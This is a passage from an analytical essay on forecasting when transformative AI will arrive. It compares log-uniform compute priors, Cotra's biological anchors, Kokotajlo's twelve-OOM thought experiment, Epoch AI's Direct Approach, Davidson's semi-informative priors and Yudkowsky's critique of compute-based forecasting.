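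Averaging over possible dates for the burst doesn't fully solve the problem, because the date is correlated with the compute requirement. If TAI needs relatively little compute, automating research probably does too, and the burst comes early. Suppose automating research always takes two OOMs less compute than TAI, and the burst then covers that gap within a year. TAI arrives by 2030 if research is automated by the end of 2029. Compute has grown by three OOMs by then, so TAI arrives by 2030 for any requirement up to five OOMs away. The chance of TAI by 2030 rises from 20% to 25%, and the chance by 2040 rises from 35% to 43.5%, so the fraction of the 2040 chance that falls by 2030 stays at 57%. With a gap of four OOMs, the chances are 35% and 53.5%, and the fraction is 65%.

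A forecaster who expects strong feedback should therefore convert the probability of automated research first, since the path up to that point depends less on AI, and then add the time from there to TAI. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) divides the problem similarly. It first forecasts an "automated coder", AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It expresses the requirement for that milestone as an amount of effective compute, which the project originally estimated from METR's task lengths and now also estimates from AI's effect on productivity and revenue.

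## Priors built from biological and scaling estimates

The log-uniform prior suits a forecaster who knows two bounds and little else. Forecasters who thought they had more information estimated how much compute particular ways of building TAI would need, or used the performance of existing models to look for a tighter upper bound. Their distributions put more probability on some orders of magnitude than others, and can give much lower near-term probabilities than the log-uniform prior does on the same compute path.

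### Cotra's six anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. She drew a distribution for each of six anchors, weighted each distribution by the probability that its anchor was the right guide, and added them up.

Two of the anchors are totals: the computation a brain performs by the age of 32, and the computation of all animal brains since neurons first evolved. Three others start from the brain's speed. Cotra's central estimate was that a transformative model would run on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. Judging by the neural networks of 2020, such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly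 fewer than the brain has synapses. Its training compute is then

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α.

Here F is the compute per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of data points the model needs. With α at about 0.8, a model ten times as large needs about six times as many data points. H is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a small change to the model has helped. Cotra calls it "effective horizon length", but "feedback time" avoids confusion with a forecast's horizon.

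Feedback time was Cotra's largest uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately. But a transformative model might need abilities that evolution selected over generations, such as learning a complex new skill over months, and feedback on those could take subjective years. Cotra split the range from one second to 32 years into three parts, each spanning three orders of magnitude, and treated each part as an anchor.

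The genome anchor keeps the same speed but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. Cotra doubted that researchers could design a model that compact, and saw some evidence against the idea in a comparison with mice. The mouse genome is about as large as the human genome, so this anchor implies that a mouse-sized model that could learn a new game in a subjective hour should have cost only about $2.25 million to train, but researchers had tried to build such fast learners without success.

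| Anchor | Median (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Main source of spread | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | Adjustment with a standard deviation of 5 OOMs, skewed upward | 5% |
| Neural network, short feedback | 10^31 | Feedback time from 1 second to 17 minutes | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 OOMs either way in parameters; feedback time from 1 to 32 years | 10% |
| Neural network, medium feedback | 3 × 10^34 | Feedback time from 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
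| Neural network, long feedback | 10^38 | Feedback time from 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | Adjustment with a standard deviation of 5 OOMs, skewed downward | 10% |
| Above all six | – | – | 10% |

The neural network anchors also inherit Cotra's uncertainty about the model's speed and about how its need for data grows with size.

She then cut the low end of every distribution. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, used about 10^23 FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. She reasoned that if slightly more compute were enough for TAI, some company would already have bought it. She therefore gave no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions at higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, about 10% of the short-feedback anchor's, and less than 5% of each of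 the others.

Cotra reserved the last 10% for requirements above all the anchors, and in her timeline it counts as no TAI this century. She thought 25% would be defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. AlphaStar had used less compute than evolution used in a second, yet machine learning had already made progress on object recognition and motor control, which took evolution far longer than a second.

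The weights are personal judgements, and Cotra presented them that way. She gave an 80% chance that the compute estimated by the long-feedback anchor, or less, would be enough, but could imagine someone else saying a third. The economist David Roodman objected in 2020 that the anchors contradict one another (*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*). A forecaster who doesn't know which of several incompatible hypotheses is true can still reasonably weight them all, though the contradiction would be a flaw in an average of measurements. The choice of weights also affects the median less than one might expect. Astral Codex Ten points out that the high and low anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the medium-feedback anchor barely changes the result.

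### From the anchors to a conversion fraction

According to Epoch AI's summary, the distribution and Cotra's forecast of affordable compute together imply a probability of TAI of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050. The conversion fraction for 2030, which is the probability of TAI before 2030 given that it arrives before 2050, is 8/47, or 17%.

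The log-uniform fraction for the same path is much higher. Cotra assumed that a training run would cost a billion dollars by 2025, a thousand times as much as AlphaStar, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and algorithms to become twice as efficient every two to three years. By 2030, spending adds 3.75 OOMs over AlphaStar, and cheaper hardware and better algorithms add about 1.2 each. The total is about six OOMs by 2030 and about twelve by 2050. If probability is spread evenly over those twelve OOMs, the fraction is 50%, so Cotra's 47% by 2050 would imply 24% by 2030.

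Her cut at the low end explains only part of the gap. Applying it to an even spread removes about half the probability between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, so those four orders of magnitude count as two and the fraction becomes 4/10, or 40%. The rest of the gap comes from the anchors, since 55% of the weight is on those with medians of 3 × 10^34 FLOP or more.

Other inputs to the same model change the fraction even more. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's best guess alongside her conservative and aggressive versions. Her best guess is 18% by 2036 and 80% by 2100, so the earlier probability is just over a fifth of the later one. (In 2022 she gave her earlier figure for 2036 as 15%.) The fraction is one-half in the aggressive version (45% and 90%) and 3% in the conservative version (2% and 60%). Adopting Cotra's method therefore does not settle how to convert a late probability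 into an early one.

### The 5% on a human lifetime

Kokotajlo was perplexed by the gap between Cotra's 5% for the lifetime anchor and the roughly 25% from an even spread of probability. Cotra had added three orders of magnitude to the anchor, partly because human technology compares poorly with nature. In a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, artefacts typically cost three to five orders of magnitude more to make than their natural counterparts.

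She had several reasons for the low weight. Even after the increase, the anchor implied a good chance that $30 million to $1 billion would have bought a transformative model in 2020, and companies that could easily have afforded this hadn't done it. It also implied that world growth could jump from about 3% a year to about 30% without passing through intermediate rates. And a model could be that cheap only if it were far smaller than a brain and learned from very quick feedback, or if it learned from far less data than existing trends suggest. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play.

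The argument from data is weaker than it looks. A hundred lifetimes of brain computation come to 10^26 FLOP, and 10,000 lifetimes to 10^28, so a model could need that much experience and still have a compute requirement near the anchor's median. Cotra also used this evidence twice, first to raise the anchor and then to justify its low weight. The argument from markets is better, but Cotra says it weakens between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP and is not particularly strong evidence against requirements above that range, which include the anchor's median.

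*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, by Kokotajlo, argues against another reason for pessimism, that brains are so complex and efficient that engineers will struggle to match them. Evolution tends to produce complex, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would serve people almost as well. Aeroplanes, for example, didn't have to copy birds. Kokotajlo presented this argument as only weak evidence for using a human lifetime as an anchor.

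The 5% and the 25% aren't quite comparable, because half of the lifetime anchor's probability lies above 10^28 FLOP and the lower tail of the short-feedback anchor adds some below it. A fairer comparison is the total probability below 10^29 FLOP, roughly where Cotra's path stands in 2030. Her distribution has about 8% there and the even spread has 28%, or 21% after her cut at the low end. Kokotajlo's complaint holds up, though the gap is smaller than fivefold.

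### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo thought the largest disagreement was over how much of the distribution should lie below 10^35 FLOP. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* describes a hypothetical in which computers became a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. By 2020, DeepMind would have used 10^35 FLOP on its StarCraft program instead of 10^23. Cotra's distribution implies about a 50% chance that somebody would have built TAI within a few years. Kokotajlo put the chance at 90%, and at 99% before allowing for other people's views and for problems he hadn't thought of.

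He supported this with five projects that might fit the budget:

- A version of AlphaStar as large as a human brain, trained on all 30,000 or so games in an online store and on predicting text and video. The games would take about 10^34 FLOP.
- A language model with 10^17 parameters, working in large organisations of copies that split up tasks and check one another's work. Developers would run 50,000 such organisations at a time, keep the best, and repeat this for 50,000 generations.
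- A rerun of evolution in a virtual world. By Cotra's estimate this is a million times too expensive, but the designers could start with large-brained animals and breed them for intelligence.
- Engineering software that simulates and improves millions of designs, as NASA had once done on a small scale for a spacecraft antenna.
- A simulated brain, copied roughly from a scan, with the unknown details filled in by trial and error. One simulated year costs about 10^25 FLOP, so the budget covers 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

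The brain simulation project drew the sharpest objection. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, calculated that applying the same method to a nematode with 302 neurons would cost about $3, yet as far as he knew, nobody had produced a convincing simulated worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each neuron individually and human genes can't, but he still thought brain simulation was the least likely of the five projects to work. After further discussion, he also gave a 20% chance that scaling would level off within the first six orders of magnitude, which would probably make the language model project fail.

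Carlsmith's 65% for twelve OOMs was the sum of three parts. He put 35% on scaled-up language models being enough. If they failed, he gave the game-trained brain 40%, which adds 26 points. If both failed, he gave everything else 10%, which adds 4 points. He thought brain scans would contribute almost nothing that ordinary neural networks couldn't.

Carlsmith also distrusted the exercise itself, because he worried that the intuition came from the sheer size of a trillion rather than from any model of how compute turns into abilities. He wanted to see how the same method would have performed in earlier decades. Training runs grew by well over twelve OOMs between the first neural networks of the 1950s and GPT-3, with many new ideas along the way, and TAI didn't follow. He accepted that 2020 was different, because training runs were approaching the scale of the brain and scaling had a record of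 success. These differences are a fair defence of the thought experiment, but they make 65% look as reasonable as 90%.

### From twelve orders of magnitude to six

Kokotajlo's conclusion about dates depends on how much of the probability below 10^35 FLOP lies near the low end of that range, because developers were not going to have 10^35 FLOP any time soon, and he didn't claim they would. He was confident that if six more orders of magnitude of compute were enough with 2020 ideas, TAI would arrive by 2030.

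Reviewers objected that he had given no reason to think six orders of magnitude would be enough. They argued that describing how to make a product for a trillion dollars shouldn't make anyone more optimistic about making it for a million. All five projects needed close to the full compute budget, so they thought the argument should raise the probability of requirements just below 10^35 FLOP and barely change the rest of the distribution.

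Kokotajlo answered that evidence against high requirements should raise all the lower ones in proportion, but a reviewer showed that this isn't always so. Suppose you toss two fair coins and score 1 if the first lands heads, 2 if the first lands tails and the second heads, and 3 if both land tails. The probabilities of the three scores are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you learn that the second coin landed heads, a score of 3 is impossible, and scaling up the other two in proportion would give 67% and 33%. The right answer is 50% each, because the second coin carries no information about the first. Similarly, TAI within four OOMs may depend on a lucky combination of techniques that has nothing to do with whether brute scaling works at twelve OOMs.

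Kokotajlo accepted the example but doubted that it applied to AI. His projects would work almost as well with eleven OOMs, and nearly as well with ten, so anyone who finds them persuasive should also put less probability on requirements just below twelve. He suggested that anyone who gives an 80% chance to twelve OOMs being enough should give at least 50% to nine and at least 25% to six. The reviewer ended up between the two positions, holding that the probability of a low requirement should rise, but less than proportionally.

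The choice of rule matters more than the thought experiment. Suppose someone starts from Cotra's distribution, which puts about 8% probability below 10^29 FLOP and 50% below 10^35, and raises the second figure to 80% because of the five projects.

| Rule for the probability below 10^35 FLOP | Chance that 10^29 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|
| Leave the first six OOMs as they were | 8% |
| Scale up everything below 10^35 in proportion | 13% |
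| Use the curve Kokotajlo drew for someone determined to avoid short timelines | 20% |
| Spread the 80% evenly from 10^23 to 10^35 | 40% |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of five, although every row gives the same probability at 10^35. Raising the probability at that bound from 50% to 80% multiplies the near-term chance by only 1.6 under proportional scaling. Kokotajlo's argument that the curve shouldn't be too steep near the bound rules out the first row for most people, but it doesn't justify the last. That requires a positive reason to treat the first six OOMs like the next six, either ignorance or evidence about how existing methods scale.

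### A bound from scaling laws

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, a way to bound the training compute needed without relying on biology. *Timelines to Transformative AI* groups it with Cotra's method because both assume that larger training runs will keep producing more capable models.

The method starts from how well a language model predicts human text. A model's prediction error has two parts: the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove, and a gap g that shrinks as the model improves. The gap also measures how easy it is to tell the model's writing from a person's. Suppose an ideal judge, who knows how likely the person and the model each are to write any given word, reads a passage by a person. Each token adds g, on average, to the logarithm of the odds that a person wrote it. To reach odds of ten to one, the judge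 needs a passage of about

k = ln(10)/g tokens.

Real judges are less perceptive and need s times as much text. If they can't tell the model's output from a scientist's over the length of a paper, the model can presumably do the intellectual work that goes into writing papers. The compute used to train it should then be enough for TAI. That amount is an upper bound because a model could do useful science without imitating scientists so closely, and because there may be training methods that need less compute.

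Under the scaling law that DeepMind published with its Chinchilla model in 2022, the gap g is about 0.155 for an efficient training run of 10^25 FLOP, and it shrinks by about 30% with each further order of magnitude of compute. The ideal judge needs about 15 tokens to identify the model at 10^25 FLOP and about 180 at 10^32. If people need fifty times as much text, they can identify the smaller model after about 740 tokens and the larger one after about 8,800, which is roughly the length of a paper, so the bound is about 10^32 FLOP.

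This figure is very sensitive to its inputs. Making the model convincing over ten times as much text takes about 6.5 OOMs more compute, so if people need only five times as much text as the ideal judge, the bound rises from 10^32 to between 10^38 and 10^39 FLOP. At 10^32 FLOP, the gap is less than 1% of the total prediction error, so a small mistake in the fitted curve could shift the bound by many OOMs. A finished paper also omits the failed experiments and discarded ideas behind it, so a model might learn to write convincing papers without learning how to do the research. The Direct Approach's bound is therefore hardly more reliable than Cotra's, even though it uses measured quantities instead of guesses about worms and brains.

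Like the thought experiment, it also leaves open how to spread probability below the bound. Epoch AI built an interactive model based on the approach, and *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares some of the model's inputs with the views of participants in a forecasting tournament. Those inputs include the cost of the largest training run in 2023 and the yearly growth in spending, which affect the projected growth of training compute but not the distribution over how much is required.

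Barnett used judgement to set the shape of his 2023 distribution, a bell curve centred on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. Cotra's median of about 10^35 FLOP assumes 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate Astral Codex Ten takes from Epoch AI's data, her median falls to about 10^33.6 FLOP in 2023 terms, within two orders of magnitude of Barnett's. The two distributions differ more in their upper tails. Barnett's puts about 0.1% of its probability above 10^41 FLOP, while Cotra reserved 10% for requirements above all her anchors.

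Barnett's bell curve puts less probability on the low end of the compute range than an even spread does. Given that GPT-4's compute wasn't enough, the bell curve puts about 10% on the next three orders of magnitude and 30% on the three after that, while a prior that spreads 85% evenly between 10^23 and 10^41 FLOP puts 16% on each. Barnett's curve therefore implies that the yearly probability of transformative AI should rise for some time, even if training compute keeps growing at the same rate.

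### Where the forecasters stand now

None of the three would now defend the early figures unchanged. Cotra had moved her median to about 2040 by 2022. She has since joined METR and now scores her own short-range forecasts in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. In the newsletter's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January predictions about software engineering already looked much too conservative about a month later. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. That prediction was in doubt by the summer, though the newsletter's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) calls the evidence ambiguous. In January she also put a 10% chance on the near-full automation of AI research and development in 2026. In 2020 she had given TAI, a more demanding milestone, about 8% for the whole decade.

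Kokotajlo kept Cotra's structure of a requirement and a path but, as *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* puts it, threw out the anchors and used his own estimates of the requirement. He recalls that changing each input in her spreadsheet to a value he thought more accurate gave a median of around 2030. He accepts that his intuitions influence the inputs he chooses, and says that working with the model has changed those intuitions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter.

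Barnett left Epoch AI in 2025 to co-found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. His 2023 median of 2045 was for explosive economic growth or a catastrophe, and forecasts for events of that size have moved less than forecasts for automated coding. Cotra's 2020 definition was similarly strict, requiring software that would raise world growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if used wherever profitable. At least one defender of the 2020 report still considers a median of about 2050 reasonable on that definition, and personally expects 2045.

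## Priors that update on each failed increase in compute

Cotra and Barnett both estimated how much compute TAI would need. Tom Davidson, who later built the takeoff model, made no such estimate in his Open Philanthropy report on AGI, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He asks what probability of AGI by 2036 would be reasonable for someone who has been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and has heard only about the field's inputs and its lack of success. He counts a system as AGI only if it costs no more than a human doing the same work. In his answer, each failed increase in compute is evidence that the next one will fail too, whereas under a log-uniform prior, a failure makes success at the next OOM more likely.

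### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before any observations, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that the sun rises tomorrow is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

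Each year of AGI research is a trial that could have succeeded. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures up to the end of 2020, the chance of AGI is 1/66 in 2021, a little less in each later year, and 20% in total over the sixteen years to the end of 2036.

Before any failures, the rule gives AGI an implausibly high chance of arriving soon: 50% in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial, rising to 99% if a trial lasts a month and falling to 83% if it lasts two years. People knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, but the rule doesn't account for this. Davidson argues that the initial optimism carries over into the later probabilities, so that even the rule's 20% chance of AGI by 2036 is too high.

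### Four inputs

Davidson's version keeps the trials but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. The first-trial probability, p, is the chance that the first trial succeeds, which Laplace's rule fixes at one half. The start time determines which failures count. The trial definition can use years, researchers or compute. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly the forecaster abandons the first-trial probability as failures mount. After n failures, the next trial succeeds with probability

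1/(1/p + n/v).

The term "virtual success" comes from Laplace's formula, which works as if someone had seen one success and one failure before the real trials began. Suppose the first trial's chance of success, p, is 1/100, and the first hundred trials fail. The chance for the next trial falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson thinks using between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes gives the most sensible updates, and he mostly uses 1.

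With one virtual success, the chance of success in at least one of the next m trials is

m/(1/p + n + m − 1).

With Laplace's p of 1/2, 64 failures and 16 trials to come, the formula gives 16/81, or the same 20% as before. With Davidson's preferred p of 1/300, it gives 16/379, or 4%.

Davidson reached 1/300 by comparing AGI with other achievements. He listed eleven major successes of scientific fields, which took a median of 75 years, and concluded that 1/300 a year was a conservative estimate after allowing for the fact that he had picked successes. If the Neolithic and industrial revolutions are the only two comparable transformations so far, they suggest at most 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and accepts anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

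When p is this low, the failures so far make little difference. Without them, a p of 1/300 would give a 5% chance of AGI over sixteen years instead of 4%, and a p of 1/1,000 would give 1.6% instead of 1.5%. So within this framework, somebody who puts AGI by 2036 at 1% must think that it looked extremely hard before anyone had tried, because decades of failure can't justify so low an estimate.

### Trials measured in compute

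In the compute version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. One OOM contains about 231 trials, because 1.01 to the power of 231 is about 10.

Davidson uses percentages because of a simple model of research. Let A be the level of AI technology and C the compute of the largest run so far:

dA/dt = δ · (dC/dt) · A^φ.

The constant φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders further progress. If φ is below 1, as Davidson infers from the record of twentieth-century research, the level of technology A grows in proportion to C^(1/(1−φ)), so each 1% increase in compute C improves the technology by a fixed percentage. He also assumes that every 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

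It is easier to work in OOMs. Let K be the number of OOMs beyond the starting point at which the initial probability of success reaches 50%, which is (1/p − 1)/231. If developers have already covered D OOMs without success, the chance that they succeed within the next d is

d/(K + D + d).

Davidson still needs a value of p for compute, and he gets one partly from the value for calendar years. OpenAI found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ImageNet score 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Davidson estimates the total number of researcher-years in AI doubled over the same period, so he treats a 1% increase in research as equivalent to about 5% more compute. Research fields typically grow by about 4.3% a year, so a year of research corresponds to about 23% more compute. (His shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* rounds this to 20%.) If a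 23% increase in compute has a first-trial probability of 1/300, a 1% increase has a first-trial probability of about 1/6,300, and K is about 27.

He starts counting from the compute that one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by 11 OOMs and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on GPT-3, so D was nearly 18. He expected prices to fall by another two OOMs by 2036. If the largest run by then costs $100 million, d is 3.3 and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7%. If it costs $100 billion, d is 6.3 and the chance is 12%.

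He also set p from biology. One version gives AGI a 50% chance by the time a training run reaches the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime. Another puts the 50% point at evolution's 10^41 FLOP but starts counting failures only at 10^21 FLOP, enough to run a brain for two weeks. The reasoning is that developers would have to run an AGI for at least that long to find its bugs, so failures below 10^21 FLOP provide no evidence. For comparison, he included a log-uniform prior between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP, with 20% of the probability above that range.

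| How Davidson sets the prior | Start of counting | AGI by 2036, $100 million run | AGI by 2036, $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the calendar-year value | $1 of compute in 1956 | 7% | 12% |
| 50% by a lifetime's compute | $1 of compute in 1956 | 9% | 16% |
| 50% by evolution's compute | 10^21 FLOP | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform up to evolution's compute | 10^21 FLOP | 15% | 29% |

The evolution version gives higher probabilities than the lifetime version, even though it assumes AGI needs far more compute. The lifetime version put even odds on AGI by about the scale of GPT-3, so it has to update on nearly 18 OOMs of increases in compute that failed to produce AGI, compared with only about 2.5 for the evolution version.

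### Why compute gives a higher figure

Davidson's central estimates for AGI by 2036 are 4% with calendar-year trials, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute. The rise from 4% to 8% comes from counting more trials. He estimated that the total number of AI researcher-years was growing by 11% a year instead of the usual 4.3%, so each calendar year counts as about two and a half ordinary years of research. That makes 159 failures by 2020 and 40 more trials by 2036, and 40/(299 + 159 + 40) is 8%.

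Compute grows faster still. On his two spending assumptions, the sixteen years to 2036 contain as many trials as 37 or 69 ordinary years of research. This raises the figure to about 10%. The rest of the increase, to 15%, comes mainly from the versions that start counting at 10^21 FLOP, which have half the weight in his average. A forecaster who thinks the failures of the 1970s are informative about today's methods should stay closer to 10%.

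His combined estimate gives 30% initial weight to each type of trial and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight away from the versions that gave AGI by 2020 the highest probability. For example, an even split between calendar years and the lifetime version becomes 62% to 38%. He arrives at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with low and high estimates of 1% and 18%. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 lowers the 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years remain.

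### Falling and rising hazards

The evolution version and the log-uniform prior give similar probabilities of AGI by 2036, but they diverge as compute grows. The table shows the hazard for the next OOM if nobody has built AGI yet. The evolution version's hazard is 1/(21 + D), where D is the number of OOMs above 10^21 FLOP. The log-uniform prior's hazard is the 4% it assigns to each OOM divided by the probability that remains.

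| Largest run so far | Evolution version | Log-uniform, 20% above 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| 10^31 FLOP | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| 10^36 FLOP | 2.8% | 10% |
| 10^40 FLOP | 2.5% | 17% |

The log-uniform hazard rises because the forecaster remains confident that 10^41 FLOP would probably be enough. In Davidson's model, the forecaster has no such upper bound and is uncertain how hard the whole problem is, so each failure lowers their estimate of the chance of success at every remaining order of magnitude.

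Davidson accepts that his model handles an upper bound badly. Suppose somebody rules out AGI below 10^20 FLOP and is 90% sure that 10^40 FLOP would be enough. Because the model's distribution has a long tail, it can meet the second condition only by putting more than half the probability below 10^23 FLOP. Raising the 90% to 95% lowers the median to about 10^21 FLOP. He recommends a log-uniform prior for anyone who trusts an upper bound. The dispute over whether evolution's compute is an upper bound therefore also affects whether the hazard should rise or fall.

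### The conversion fraction

Suppose developers will add d₁ OOMs by an earlier date and d₂ by a later one. Dividing the two probabilities gives a conversion fraction of

(d₁/d₂) × (K + D + d₂)/(K + D + d₁).

The first factor is the log-uniform fraction. The second is greater than 1 because d₂ is greater than d₁, so Davidson's model always puts a larger share of the probability before the earlier date than a log-uniform prior does.

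How much larger depends on the late probability, L. Since L equals d₂/(K + D + d₂), the fraction can also be written as

d₁/[(1 − L)·d₂ + L·d₁].

If training compute grows by two OOMs by 2030 and five by 2045, a log-uniform prior places 40% of L, the probability of AGI by 2045, in the period up to 2030. Davidson's model places 45% there if L is 20% and 77% if L is 80%. Under that model, someone who is 80% confident of AGI by 2045 would therefore give it a 62% chance by 2030, nearly double the 32% under the log-uniform prior.

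But an 80% chance of AGI by 2045 requires K + D to be just 1.25 OOMs, which doesn't fit Davidson's own inputs. In the evolution version with the largest run at 10^27 FLOP, K + D is 26 OOMs, which gives AGI a 16% chance by 2045 and a 7% chance by 2030. The 2030 chance is then 44% of the 2045 chance, hardly different from the log-uniform fraction. A forecaster who is confident of AGI by 2045 usually has reasons that aren't in this framework, and shouldn't use its formula to derive a probability for 2030 from that confidence.

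Davidson's combined forecast concentrates probability early for another reason. It assumes that spending on the largest training run will stop growing in 2036 and that growth in research will fall to its usual rate, so fewer trials take place each year after that. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the forecast as about 6% before 2030 and 11% before 2050. About 55% of the probability before 2050 therefore falls before 2030, compared with 17% for Cotra's distribution.

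### Whether research is a series of trials

AI researchers build on earlier work, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957 however lucky they were, so AI research is not a series of independent attempts with a constant chance of success. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed Davidson's work before publication, discussed this problem with him.

Davidson's main reply, in the twelfth appendix to the report, is that the trials are dispensable because the forecast depends only on the distribution they imply over the total input AGI requires. In the compute version with one virtual success, the probability that AGI needs more than D OOMs beyond the starting point is K/(K + D). A forecaster could write down that formula directly, without mentioning trials, and get the same hazards and conversion fractions. He argues that any other reasonable distribution based on the same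 views about difficulty, past failure and future growth would change the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two.

He tested this with a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements. He held the chance of AGI in the first hundred years of research at 25%, and the 4.2% for calendar-year trials rose to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. The chance of success was lower in the early decades and higher later. When the achievements had to come in sequence, the yearly probabilities were again within a factor of two of the original after about fifty years.

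These results depend on not knowing how many achievements remain. If someone starts from Laplace's rule and knows that three independent achievements are still missing after 64 years of work on each, the chance by 2036 drops from 20% to 0.8%. The reply works for the person in isolation, but not for anyone who thinks they can see what today's systems lack. It also weakens the case for a falling hazard because, as Davidson acknowledges, there is no particular motivation for this family of distributions without the trials. His separate argument for the long run is that after 10,000 years of failed effort, nobody should give the next year the same chance of success as the first. That is persuasive for 10,000 years but has little bearing on the next few OOMs.

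Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, begins by complaining that key assumptions are scattered in less than ideal mathematical papers, so readers have to dig for them. Another academic reviewer called Davidson's work the most serious attempt they had seen to predict when AGI will arrive, but wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. The reviewer expected a government hostile to AI research, or a breakthrough, to change the chance of success along the way.

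That reviewer's main concern was that a single probability hides how little anyone knows. They preferred to keep several weighted distributions and choose the action that limits the worst weighted regret. Davidson replied with an example about funding AI safety research. Funding it has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if AGI is far off, while not funding it has a payoff of 1 either way. If four of five equally weighted distributions place AGI far off and one places it near, funding has an expected payoff of only 0.6, so someone maximising the expected payoff wouldn't fund it. Someone minimising the worst regret would, because the regret is 2 for wrongly declining and 1 for wrongly funding.

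## Whether compute is the right quantity to forecast from

If available compute were no help in predicting when TAI will arrive, the log-uniform prior and Cotra's anchors would be useless, and only Davidson's versions based on years and researchers would still be usable. Some critics think this is roughly true. They argue that engineers use computation too differently from nature for any comparison to help, that training data will run short before chips do, or that somebody will find a method that needs far less compute. The best replies show that compute is still informative, but they justify using it for forecasts about 2060 more than for forecasts about 2030.

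### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) as a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters. The first is with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to match this by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but AI was still nowhere near human level.

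According to Yudkowsky, the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of available computing power but nothing for the other two. As knowledge grows, the compute required falls, and at some point the rising supply will meet it. Nobody can date that point from the supply of compute alone.

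Yudkowsky argues that estimates of evolution's compute and Cotra's report share a flaw, which is that they compare amounts of computation between systems that use it differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy differently. People know much less about how brains and future AIs use computation, but he expects that anyone who learned the details would find just as large a difference. He concludes that forecasters should discount the comparison now.

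Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, which halves the compute requirement every two to three years, against the past. At that rate, programmers using 2006 techniques could have matched AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its compute. He finds this absurd. Networks more than a few layers deep barely worked in 2006. The winning entry in a 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models because its designers had no standard way to get better results from a single larger one.

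Later evidence supports him on this point. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM quadrupled as compute grew thirtyfold, so no single multiplier converts the compute of one design into that of the other. Effective compute is a reasonable unit for comparing neighbouring generations of models, but it is doubtful for comparing 2026 with 2045. In a conversion fraction for 2030 and 2045, the distance in effective compute to 2045 is therefore less trustworthy than the distance to 2030.

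### Karnofsky's soft bounds

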